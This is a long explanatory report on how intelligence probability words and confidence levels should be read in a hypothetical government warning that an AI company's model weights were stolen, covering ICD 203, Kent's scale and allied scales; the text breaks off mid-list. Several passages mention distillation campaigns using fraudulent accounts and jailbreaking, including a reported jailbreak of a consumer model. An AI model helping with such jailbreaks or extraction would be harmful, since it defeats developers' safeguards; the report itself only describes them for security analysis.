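# Estimative language and confidence levels in warnings of AI model weight theft

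## How a warning of possible weight theft reaches an AI company

Estimative language is the standard vocabulary intelligence analysts use to state how sure they are of a conclusion. Probability words, such as "likely" or "remote", each stand for a range of chances. Confidence levels (high, moderate or low) rate how sound the basis for a conclusion is, separately from how probable the conclusion is. Analysts built this vocabulary for government officials. It now matters to AI company executives too, because foreign states want what their companies have made, and a government that suspects a theft may describe its suspicion in these terms.

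Suppose that the chief executive of an AI developer received this message:

> We judge that a state-backed actor likely obtained a copy of the company's newest model weights this autumn. We have moderate confidence in this judgment.

The warning and the company are invented, but the warning's form follows US intelligence practice. To understand it, the executive needs to know what the thief would have taken and which rules, if any, the sender had to follow when writing it.

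### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, which is very expensive for the most capable models. The finished weights are stored as data in a file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) contrasts weights with know-how, which exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can isolate on secured servers. This makes them easier to guard, but it also means that a single successful intrusion can yield the whole model. The paper, which builds on earlier work on weight security by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, adds that access to weights can reveal some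 of the methods behind them. A thief may therefore also learn something about building the next model.

An AI company cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel leaked card numbers. The thief can run the model on their own machines, where the company cannot switch it off, monitor its use or enforce the safeguards it applies to paying customers. The thief can also make further copies. Closing the security hole can prevent another theft, but the company has no way to recover the weights already stolen. The stolen model does lose value over time as better ones appear.

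### Theft and distillation

Public discussion often confuses weight theft with distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs so that it learns to replicate the other's behaviour. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that distillation is often legitimate. It becomes adversarial when a developer uses fraudulent accounts to collect the other model's answers. Defense One (2026) reports that in February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude model.

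In such a distillation campaign, the attacker poses as a customer and never accesses the weights. The result is a different model that imitates some of the original's abilities. The campaign also leaves traces in the victim's own records of accounts and queries, which is how Anthropic could quantify it. A weight thief, by contrast, has to reach the file itself, by breaking into the network or working through an insider, and gets the whole model.

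In ordinary speech, "steal" covers both copying a model's weights and distillation, and reporters sometimes conflate the two. When the White House published a memorandum on distillation in April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities as "cracking into the United States's networks". The campaigns relied on proxy accounts and on jailbreaking, which means tricking a model past its safeguards. An executive who hears that someone has "stolen the model" should find out at once which of the two the speaker means, because a company can close accounts and limit queries to counter distillation, but neither step helps once the weights have been copied.

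### Why the company may be unable to check

A company that responds to the example warning by looking for the theft may not find out whether it happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Evidence would have to come from logs, such as a record of an unusually large transfer or of an account reading files it had no reason to read. Logs can be incomplete or out of date, and a skilled intruder may have altered them. An insider with legitimate access leaves records that look like ordinary work. Even a clear sign of intrusion does not prove that anyone obtained a complete, usable copy.

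The government's evidence may come from somewhere the company cannot look, such as a foreign network that an intelligence agency has been monitoring. The agency may refuse to share that evidence for fear of exposing how it was collected. The company and the government can then hold different evidence about the same event, and neither can fully check the other's.

Some companies have used a simpler test for theft, which is whether a similar model has appeared elsewhere. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that assessed AI risks for the US State Department, described one case to The Washington Times (2024). A security official at a leading AI lab had told a worker there that Chinese theft was no concern because no Chinese model resembling the lab's work had appeared. The Harrises were perplexed that anyone expected a state-sponsored thief to reveal what it had stolen. Their story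 is second-hand, but the objection is sound, because a state that wanted a model for its own hackers or weapons designers would have good reason to run it in secret. The test can also raise false alarms, since a rival model that resembled the lab's could be a product of distillation.

### Three kinds of message

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analytic products in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive includes a fixed table of probability words. Whether it applies to a warning that an AI company executive receives depends on what kind of message the warning is.

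ICD 203 applies in full to finished intelligence assessments, in which analysts weigh reports from several sources and draw conclusions. The directive defines judgments as "conclusions based on underlying intelligence information, analysis, and assumptions", so "we judge" in the example marks a conclusion, not something an agency saw happen. The example uses two sentences because the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same one. The directive also requires much that the example lacks: a description of the sources and their quality, the causes of the uncertainty, the plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, the signs that would change the analysts' minds.

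The usual readers of such assessments are officials with security clearances. A company is more likely to get a short extract or a spoken briefing, which may leave out the explanation of the judgment because that is the part most likely to reveal a source. The example warning is best read as an extract from a longer document. If that is right, the missing explanation may well exist, and the executive can ask for as much of it as the agency is free to share.

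In a direct notification, an agency tells a victim that an intruder has been, or may have been, in its systems. The FBI is an obvious sender. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a 2026 guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government, lists the FBI as the lead federal agency for investigating cyber intrusions. ICD 203 exempts "purely law enforcement information", and where a message mixes this with intelligence, the directive applies only to the intelligence. An FBI agent working from a criminal investigation may therefore tell a company that a theft is "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word. But the FBI also has analysts who belong to the intelligence community and follow ICD 203 when they produce intelligence analysis, so the company cannot tell from the bureau's name alone whether "likely" follows the directive's table.

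A public advisory tells everyone at once what a group of attackers is doing and how to defend against it, and it normally does not name the victims. A recent example is the September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by China-based companies, which the National Security Agency (NSA) released with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NSA is an intelligence agency, but CISA is a civilian cyber-defence agency outside the intelligence community. ICD 203 does not define "analytic product", and it is hard to tell from the text whether a joint advisory of this sort counts as one. A cautious reader would not assume that the advisory's probability words carry the ranges in the table.

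### The channels open in 2026

The clearest promise of warnings to AI companies concerns distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* summarises its four commitments: to share information with US AI companies, to help companies coordinate with one another, to develop best practices with industry, and to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable. The information to be shared includes "the tactics employed and actors involved", as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The promise covers only attempts at "unauthorized, industrial-scale distillation", so it does not extend to copying weights from a server. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, the memorandum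 also states that distilled models do not fully replicate the originals, a limit that does not apply to stolen weights.

A second presidential document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), comes closer. Section 4(c) of the June memorandum gave NSA and several cabinet-level officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. It covers distillation among other threats, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) interpreted the aim as preventing models from "being stolen, copied or compromised". The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, vetting personnel and protecting data centres, all of which are relevant to weight theft. However, companies choose whether to join, and the agencies are not required to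 share intelligence. The deadline fell in early October 2026, and there is no clear public sign of whether the agencies met it.

The task belongs to NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page says the unit's field is protecting training data, models and abilities from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", which plainly includes weight theft. Its contact with companies began before the 2026 memoranda. In September 2024 the head of NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies to share what it knew about states targeting AI. Two years later NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke of "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official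 says* (2026), but he named no companies and was discussing the agency's access to models, not warnings about theft.

Other arrangements cover related issues. An executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and their repair. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* compares it to an earlier White House proposal for an AI information-sharing centre, where critical infrastructure operators would share news of AI-related cyber threats. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill with a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report distillation to the government. Just Security presumes that the government would also share information with companies, though the provision as described is for companies to report to the government.

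Just Security reports that companies also share little with each other about distillation, because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. A company that received a warning of weight theft might well want to ask its rivals whether they had received one too, but its lawyers would probably raise the same antitrust concern.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a government warning an AI developer that someone may have stolen its model weights. This is weak evidence that no such warning exists, because agencies classify their assessments and a company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about a theft it cannot confirm.

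In the nearest public case, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict its Mythos model and the consumer version, Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, from a single unnamed source, that one reason for the order was a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. How it had done so was unclear, and the report did not allege that anyone had taken the weights. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the restrictions with the company. If both accounts are right, officials acted partly on a suspicion that they did not mention to the company in those talks.

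The presidential adviser David Sacks gave a different reason. He said the government had told Anthropic of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, and the company's chief executive had called the risk not serious and refused to fix it. This is only one side's account, but it describes a government passing a security warning to an AI developer. In Sacks's account, they disagreed about how serious the problem was, and he did not suggest that Anthropic denied the jailbreak existed.

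### What an executive would ask

This section uses the invented warning because there is no real one to examine. Only the sender can answer some of the questions it raises, while the answers to others depend on the company's own costs and habits.

- How probable is "likely", as a number?
- What does "moderate confidence" add, and should it make the company more worried or less?
- Does "likely" apply to the copying, to the state backing, to the claim that it was the newest model, or to all of these together?
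- What did the agency observe, what did it infer, and can anyone at the company see the evidence?
- Was the author writing under ICD 203?
- Will the company's lawyers, finance staff and security engineers read "likely" in the same way as the analysts who wrote it?
- How probable must the theft be before a costly protective measure is worth taking?
- Would the company do anything different if the same analysts had expressed the same judgment in other words?

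## What "likely" is meant to say

US intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a 55 to 80% chance. That definition dates from 2015, but analysts had been arguing about whether to define such words since the early 1950s.

### Kent's odds

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate, NIE 29-51, which concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellite states "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a member of the Board of National Estimates, which had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was jolted, because his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent described the exchange in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 essay for the CIA's in-house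 journal.

Kent then asked his fellow board members the same question. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of attack, though all of them had approved the same sentence. The board had by then produced 29 estimates in about five months, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed on any of them.

He thought analysts should recognise that such phrases express odds, and should state those odds properly. This applies to only some of what analysts write, as he showed with a briefing on an aerial photograph. The statement that there is a new airfield at a certain spot is close to plain fact. The statement that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield is a judgment about something already true or false, which the analyst cannot establish for certain. The statement that its owners will "probably" lengthen the runway is a judgment about something nobody may know yet, because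 the owners may not have decided. The example warning resembles the judgment about the airfield's purpose. The weights either have been stolen or have not, and a thief would know, so "likely" expresses how strongly the analysts' evidence points to theft.

With a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, Kent first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They gave this up because the distinctions were finer than intelligence data could support. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five grades:

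| Phrase | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent treated "likely" as a synonym for "probable" and left "possible" out of the table. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only for important matters that were neither certain nor impossible and for which they could not offer odds. They were never to attach an adjective to it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

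Some of Kent's colleagues resisted fixed definitions. He called them "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets held that a writer on speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions give language a bogus precision. They also liked phrases such as "may well", which hint at odds where the evidence would not support "probably". Kent called this fudging. He had no good answer to their argument that many readers are poets too. Even if an analyst takes every word from the table, a reader who has never seen it will understand those words in their everyday sense. Kent admitted the point and wrote, "I am not reconciled; I deplore it." The objection probably applies even more to a company executive, who has less reason than an official to have seen such a table. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general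 agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

Kent gave up on an official vocabulary and settled for repeatedly pressing his colleagues on the issue. In a later introduction to his essay, the CIA's editors called it a classic but noted that his efforts to put numbers on judgments "did not prevail".

### The 1976 trial of percentages

Kent's table had more success with the military. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts how the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed it inside the covers of its estimates under General Daniel Graham, who had once worked for Kent. In January 1976 the agency tried out percentages. Senior readers at the Pentagon, above all Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, had been complaining about phrases such as "it is believed". General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA that May, thought that if weather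 forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could too.

In selected reports, DIA analysts gave the percentage chance that a judgment was valid, and a letter, A, B or C, for high, medium or low confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers of one series, and 128 (17%) replied. Most of them liked the percentages and reported more confidence in the DIA's judgments as a result. Few liked the letters. With so few replies, the respondents may have been mainly readers who already had strong views, and the survey measured whether they liked the numbers, not whether they understood the judgments better. The DIA was satisfied, however, and from July 1976 it put percentages on every major judgment in that series and dropped the letters.

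The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and Marchio thinks it probably continued for a couple of years after that. The archives contain no definitive explanation of why it stopped. Marchio attributes it mainly to the loss of its backers. The White House committee that had pressed for better statements of uncertainty ended in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Demand outside the Pentagon was also weak. In interviews for an April 1977 study, 97 producers and readers of intelligence were content with "probably" and "likely", although they conceded that the words meant different things to different people. None of them cited the numerical experiments as a model to follow.

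Some DIA analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look like a measurement. Marchio records this fear but gives no case in which a reader was misled. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the reports, complained that analysts lacked training and that nobody consistently tracked how often their judgments proved right. Without such a record, neither the agency nor its readers could check the judgments' calibration, such as whether those marked 70% came true about 70% of the time.

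Other agencies had their own conventions, which could lapse without outsiders noticing. SIDtoday's *Write Right* (2005), a column in an internal NSA newsletter that became public with the Snowden files, answered a question from a veteran writer of intelligence reports. He remembered using "probable" for about 80% and "possible" for about 20%, although Kent had tried to stop people from attaching odds to "possible", and he asked whether colleagues still used the words this way. The columnist confirmed that the agency had once tried to put numbers on such words. A 1985 style manual had a scale from A to D, with a numerical equivalent and suggested words for each level. By 2005, the advice was to choose words the writer was comfortable with and could defend, and to use them consistently within a report. "Probable" therefore no longer had a fixed number at the NSA, which now has the task of working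 with AI companies on model theft.

### The table in ICD 203

Pressure for a common scale returned after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons. From about 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the most senior joint estimates, printed a box in them that explained its vocabulary. The box arranged the probability words in order along a line, without numbers. ODNI staff drafted a standard in 2007 and 2008, but it never became policy. In December 2014 Marchio described a plan to put an adaptation of Kent's table into ICD 203, and the version of the directive that took effect on 2 January 2015 contains the table that ODNI still uses:

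| Chance | First row of terms | Second row of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain |

The original table lists the terms in rows across the page. "Likely" and "probable" share a band, so they mean the same thing. The directive strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from different rows, and any product that does must include a disclaimer that the terms express the same assessment of probability. Otherwise a reader who saw "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next might look for a difference. The same confusion could arise between separate messages. If an AI company received "likely"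 in October and "probably" in November, the table would give it no reason to think the danger had changed, although a move to "very likely" would be an increase.

The bands differ in width. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, while "almost certain" covers only four. The odds for "likely" range from 11 to 9, little better than even, up to 4 to 1. Neighbouring bands also share their endpoints, so an analyst who estimates exactly 80% could write either "likely" or "very likely".

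"Unlikely" can be misleading when the stakes are high. Kent noticed that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, and that calling it "improbable" makes it sound easy to dismiss. Under ICD 203, analysts would call a 30% chance of weight theft "unlikely", though few companies would want to ignore that chance of having lost their best model.

"Possible", "may" and "might" do not appear in the table. In its box, the National Intelligence Council reserved "might" for cases in which analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually because information was missing or fragmentary. A notice that a company's weights "may have been stolen" therefore gives no estimate of probability, and the company should not read "may" as a lower probability than "likely".

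The table has not changed since 2015. One later amendment to the directive concerns the official who handles complaints about biased analysis, and another requires annual training for analysts. ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026, and a list by the Federation of American Scientists showed no replacement in July. Some have called for a simpler table, including a former analyst who proposed four bands in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*.

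### The same word on other scales

A warning of weight theft could also come from an allied government or rest on an ally's report. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick that British analysts use. NATO's intelligence doctrine, AJP-2.1, has a shorter scale, given here from a draft of the 2016 edition. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a similar scale for scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.

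| United States (ICD 203) | Britain | NATO | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, ≈95% to <100% | no term | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, ≈80–90% | Highly likely, >90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| **Likely, 55–80%** | **Likely or probable, ≈55–75%** | **Likely, 60–90%** | **Likely, 66–100%** |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, ≈40% to <50% | Even chance, 40–60% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
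| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, ≈25–35% | Unlikely, 10–40% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, ≈10–20% | Highly unlikely, <10% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, >0% to ≈5% | no term | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

The scales differ in structure and wording as well as in their numbers. The British scale has no term for 76 to 79% or for exactly 50%. It includes "realistic possibility", the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to abolish, although the scale does define it. The climate panel's bands are nested, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues called the boundaries "fuzzy" and advised authors to give the full range of probabilities instead of the words when they knew enough to do so. They also told authors not to use "about as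 likely as not" to express ignorance. Scott Janzwood later noted in *Confident, likely, or both* that the panel had not updated the scheme since 2010, despite criticism that its authors applied it inconsistently.

If a US analyst puts the chance of a weight theft at 57% and writes "likely", a NATO officer who reads the word by the alliance's own table will assume at least 60%. The NATO term for 57% is "even chance". A reader can also underestimate the chance. If a NATO analyst puts it at 88% and writes "likely", an American reader will take that to mean 80% at most, and will allow at least a 20% chance that nobody took the weights when the analyst allowed 12%. The US term for 88% is "very likely".

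A British "likely" is also "likely" on the American scale, because the whole British range lies inside the American one. But an American "likely" of 78% has no matching British term, since it falls in the gap between "likely" and "highly likely". Only chances between 66 and 75% count as "likely" on all four scales. An official who passes on an ally's judgment can avoid the problem by including the original percentages, or at least by naming the scale.

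A similar mismatch could occur inside the company. FIRST's *Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, guidance from an international forum of security incident responders, recommends NATO's terms for reports on cyber threats. A security team that follows it would take "likely" to mean 60 to 90% unless told that the sender was using the US table.

### A bin or a span

Even on a single scale, "55 to 80%" can mean two things. The band may be a bin, where the analyst has one best estimate, say 70%, and writes "likely" because 70 falls between 55 and 80, without showing the reader the number. Or it may be a span, where the analyst has no single number and thinks the evidence would support anything from 55 to 80%, so the band describes the analyst's own uncertainty about the chance.

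The two readings can lead to different wording. An analyst's best estimate might be 70%, even though she thinks a reasonable colleague could defend anything from 50% to 90%. The right word is "likely" if the bands are bins, but if they are spans, no term in the table fits because that range touches three bands.

The confusion arises easily because people normally use ranges to describe what might happen. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, separates statements about the chance of one outcome, such as "rain is likely", from statements about a range of amounts, such as "0–4 mm of rain". A theft has no such range, and the percentages in ICD 203 only define a word for how probable it is. But a reader used to forecasts with error margins may well take 55 to 80% as the margin around the analyst's estimate.

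ICD 203 does not specify which reading applies, though the bin fits better. Its bands touch one another and run from 1 to 99%, as an analyst would need for sorting single numbers. A span would also partly duplicate the directive's separate confidence levels. Other scales are less clear. Kent's "give or take about 12%" looks like a margin of error, and he had cut his eleven grades to five because the data were inexact. The gaps between the British bands make little sense if the bands are bins, since an analyst with an estimate of 78% would have nowhere to put it. The UK government describes its percentages as approximate and says analysts use words so that readers do not take the judgments as overly precise, which is compatible with either reading.

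The distinction hardly matters to an executive who only needs a working number. If every value in the band is equally plausible, that number is the midpoint, about 67%, on both readings. The distinction matters if the executive asks where in the band the analysts would put the probability. If they have a best estimate, they can give it, which could be useful because a company might take a costly step at 78% that it would not take at 57%. If they mean the band as a span, they can only repeat it.

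### "Likely obtained a copy"

On the ICD 203 scale, "likely" means a 55 to 80% chance, so the analysts in the example warning see a 20 to 45% chance that the actor did not obtain a copy of the weights. If they are well calibrated, at least one in five of their "likely" judgments will turn out to be false, and nearly half might if most of the probabilities were close to 55%.

"Likely" means the same thing for a past theft as for a future one, although people tend to associate probability with forecasts. ICD 203 refers to the likelihood of "an event or development" without specifying past or future, and the British guidance explicitly applies its yardstick to events that have already occurred.

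The opening words, "We judge", could seem to add further doubt to "likely". Kent listed "we believe" and "we estimate" as synonyms for "probable", and hoped that "we judge", which was then coming into use, would join them. If "we judge" and "likely" each stood for 75%, a literal-minded reader could multiply them and arrive at 56%. Kent considered this ridiculous. He would have ruled that "likely" expresses the odds and that the verb before it does not change them. "We judge" only signals a conclusion, so the executive should not lower the odds because of it.

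"Likely" is also a stronger claim than "the best explanation we have". In a warning, it means that the analysts consider theft more probable than all the alternatives combined. Suppose they had four explanations for a suspicious data transfer and gave state-backed theft 40% and the other three 20% each. Theft would be the leading explanation, but under ICD 203 it would still be "unlikely".

All of this assumes that the author chose "likely" from the table. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only "a tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts often wrote "likely" because it worked better than a percentage, and they delivered much of their best work by email or telephone, without consulting the seven-band scale. This is one person's recollection in an opinion piece that argues for a simpler table. But a short warning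 to a company is much like those emails and calls, so the executive has good reason to ask the sender whether "likely" means 55 to 80%.

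## What "moderate confidence" means, and how it has been misread

The second sentence of the example warning, "We have moderate confidence in this judgment", rates the information and reasoning behind the 55 to 80% chance given in the first. It does not change that chance. Readers easily miss this because, in everyday English, being confident of something means thinking it is true.

### A fair coin and a bent one

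Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a stranger tosses a bent coin before anyone can see which side the bend favours, an onlooker would also put the chance of heads at 50%, but with low confidence, because the figure reflects only the onlooker's ignorance.

New evidence affects the two estimates differently. Suppose each coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses. A fair coin does at least that well about once in 18 attempts, so the estimate for its next toss stays at 50%. For the bent coin, an onlooker who had thought every degree of bias equally plausible should now say 75%. (The standard formula adds one to the number of heads and two to the number of tosses, which gives 9/12.) Eight tails would have lowered the estimate to 25%. Low confidence at the start meant that new evidence could easily move the estimate in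 either direction. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into three parts, one of which is how easily new evidence could move an estimate.

Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* describes two everyday meanings of "confidence" that do not fit an intelligence estimate. One is probability, as when a football fan is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl. The other is feeling sure, which can increase as people gather information even though their answers get no more accurate. A confidence level is supposed to describe the evidence, so a bold analyst and a timid one should in principle assign the same level when they have the same evidence.

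Analysts can have high confidence in any probability, including a very low one, but low confidence is harder to combine with extreme probabilities. A National Intelligence University paper, which uses information up to April 2019 and was released by ODNI in June 2024, illustrates this with two invented countries. According to the paper, analysts could plausibly write that Sylvania "probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and that they have moderate confidence in this judgment. It would be nonsensical for them to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and that they have low confidence, presumably because poor evidence cannot justify near certainty.

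Rare events seem to be an exception. An analyst with no information about Sylvania's plans could still say that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow, because invasions are rare. That judgment could deserve low confidence because there are no sources, or high confidence because the general pattern is so strong, depending on how the analyst's agency defines the levels.

### The official definitions

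ODNI's directive ICD 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence, so analysts have to look elsewhere for the point at which moderate becomes high. It lists only the possible bases for confidence: the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and the analysts' understanding of the topic.

Most agencies took their three confidence levels from the National Intelligence Council, whose explanatory box covers both confidence and the probability words. *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which ODNI published in September 2018 to explain how analysts identify who was behind a cyber operation, gives a second set of definitions. The table paraphrases both sets.

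| Level | National Intelligence Council | 2018 cyber attribution guide |
|---|---|---|
| High | High-quality information, or a question that allows a solid judgment | Evidence puts the conclusion beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative |
| Moderate | Credibly sourced and plausible information, but not good enough or corroborated enough for "high" | Evidence is clear and convincing, with only a circumstantial case for any alternative |
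| Low | Information of doubtful credibility or plausibility, or too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or serious concerns about sources | More than half of the evidence points one way, but there are significant gaps |

The council's definitions describe the information, while the guide's describe how strongly the evidence favours one conclusion over its rivals. The guide's definitions resemble the standards of proof used in court and are much closer to probability. For example, an expert who has examined a fair coin can estimate a 50% chance of heads with high confidence under the council's definition. Under the guide's, the claim that the coin will land heads does not even reach "low" confidence, because no more than half of the evidence points to heads.

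The same problem arises with a suspected theft. Suppose that several excellent sources together suggest a 57% chance that someone copied a company's model weights. Under the council's definition, analysts might write "likely" and have high confidence in the estimate. Under the guide's definition, their confidence could hardly be above "low", because a 43% chance of no theft is a reasonable alternative. If the example warning used the guide's definition, "moderate confidence" would mean that the evidence of theft is clear and convincing. That would suggest a probability towards the top of the 55 to 80% band, whereas the council's "moderate" doesn't indicate where in the band the estimate falls.

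The council has also changed its wording. The version in the table comes from its earlier estimates and allows high confidence when a question is easy to judge, even if sources are few. Under the narrower definition attached to the 2016 assessment of Russian election interference, high confidence generally indicates "high-quality information from multiple sources". Both versions warn that a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong.

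Some private security firms have adapted these definitions for their own reports. Sophos' *Confidence Assessment* sets a stricter test for high confidence, requiring few gaps in the intelligence, few assumptions and little potential for deception. It adds that such judgments may be wrong even though the firm has "a higher degree of certainty that they are accurate", which reintroduces probability into the definition. A security team used to that scale could reasonably read a government's "moderate" as a moderate degree of certainty that the theft happened.

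### Why the two go in separate sentences

ICD 203 requires analysts to state confidence and likelihood in separate sentences "to avoid confusion". A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that a theft is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "theft". "We have moderate confidence that an actor likely obtained the weights" can seem to express doubt about the same claim twice. A numerate reader might treat "likely" as 67% and "moderate" as 60%, then multiply them to get 40%, which is "unlikely" on the directive's scale. That calculation is invalid because a confidence level is not the chance that the estimate is right.

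According to the National Intelligence University paper, senior officials complained that they could not interpret confidence statements. In response, Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance in June 2013 that distinguished confidence from probability. It defined probability as the likelihood of an event and confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, which mainly reflected how far analysts trusted their sources. Cardillo required separate statements of probability and confidence in the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council's products, but let other offices decide whether to use confidence levels at all. ODNI extended the separation to the other agencies in the 2015 version of ICD 203.

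The example warning follows the rule, and the words "in this judgment" connect its two sentences. But it doesn't give the analysts' reasons for their confidence level. In the Sylvania example, "We have moderate confidence in this judgment" is followed by "because" and those reasons. Without that clause, the executive learns that the analysts have moderate confidence but not why.

The directive also does not stop analysts from giving a confidence level without a probability. For example, they can write "We assess with high confidence that" a certain agency hacked a certain network. Readers then have to guess the probability from the confidence level alone.

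Public statements about cyber attacks often give only a confidence level or only a probability. In 2018 the CIA reportedly concluded with "high confidence" that Russian military intelligence created the destructive malware NotPetya, while Britain called the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. The American phrase describes the evidence and the British one gives a probability of at least 95%, so readers can't tell from the wording whether the two governments were equally sure. Researchers also merge the two ideas. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* examined 164 cases in which Australia, Germany, Japan or the United States publicly blamed another state for a cyber operation, and recorded "a level of confidence or likelihood" as a single feature.

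Companies can pick up this misreading from their own report templates. The *Cyber Threat Intelligence Report Template*, written for private security teams, follows ICD 203 in separating likelihood from confidence, but makes likelihood optional when the report is about a past event. A team that uses it may be accustomed to reports on past intrusions in which the confidence level is the only expression of doubt.

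### Dispute inside the agencies

US intelligence agencies used "confidence" loosely for decades before anyone required analysts to state it. The university's paper traces the term to the 1950s, when it referred to margins of error in figures such as Soviet production statistics. Kent's 1964 essay on probability words did not discuss it. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons gave confidence levels without defining them. In 2004, Congress passed a law calling for intelligence products to express "uncertainties or confidence" properly, and the first version of ICD 203, in 2007, told analysts to state a confidence level and explain it.

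Since the directive didn't define confidence levels, the agencies wrote their own definitions. Most used three levels and treated source quality as the most important factor. Some also considered the number and nature of assumptions, the difficulty of the question, or the chance of deception. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore report different levels without disagreeing about the facts. For example, an agency that looked only at a defector's record might assign "moderate" confidence to the defector's report of weight theft, while one that considered deception might assign "low" confidence.

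The argument continued after the 2015 rule on separate sentences, and agencies were still issuing new guidance notes in December 2018. One analyst on an internal forum had suggested that the community was using one scale for ideas that needed at least two. The paper makes a related criticism, that the same factors matter both for how probable an outcome is and for how much confidence the estimate deserves. A second good source, for example, may raise both. The paper also notes what "appears to be a default to 'moderate' for most products". It gives no count, so this is an impression, but the habit would be understandable, since analysts may be blamed if a "high" confidence judgment proves wrong and readers may ignore a "low" confidence one.

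The authors set out four options:

- **Reinforce** the present system, with common definitions that agencies help to write and then test before adopting. This might reduce the default to "moderate". It assumes that the underlying idea is sound, which the authors doubt.
- **Refine** the idea itself. Confidence levels have their roots in statistics, where formulas produce them, and the authors suggest that something may have been lost when analysts applied them to other kinds of evidence.
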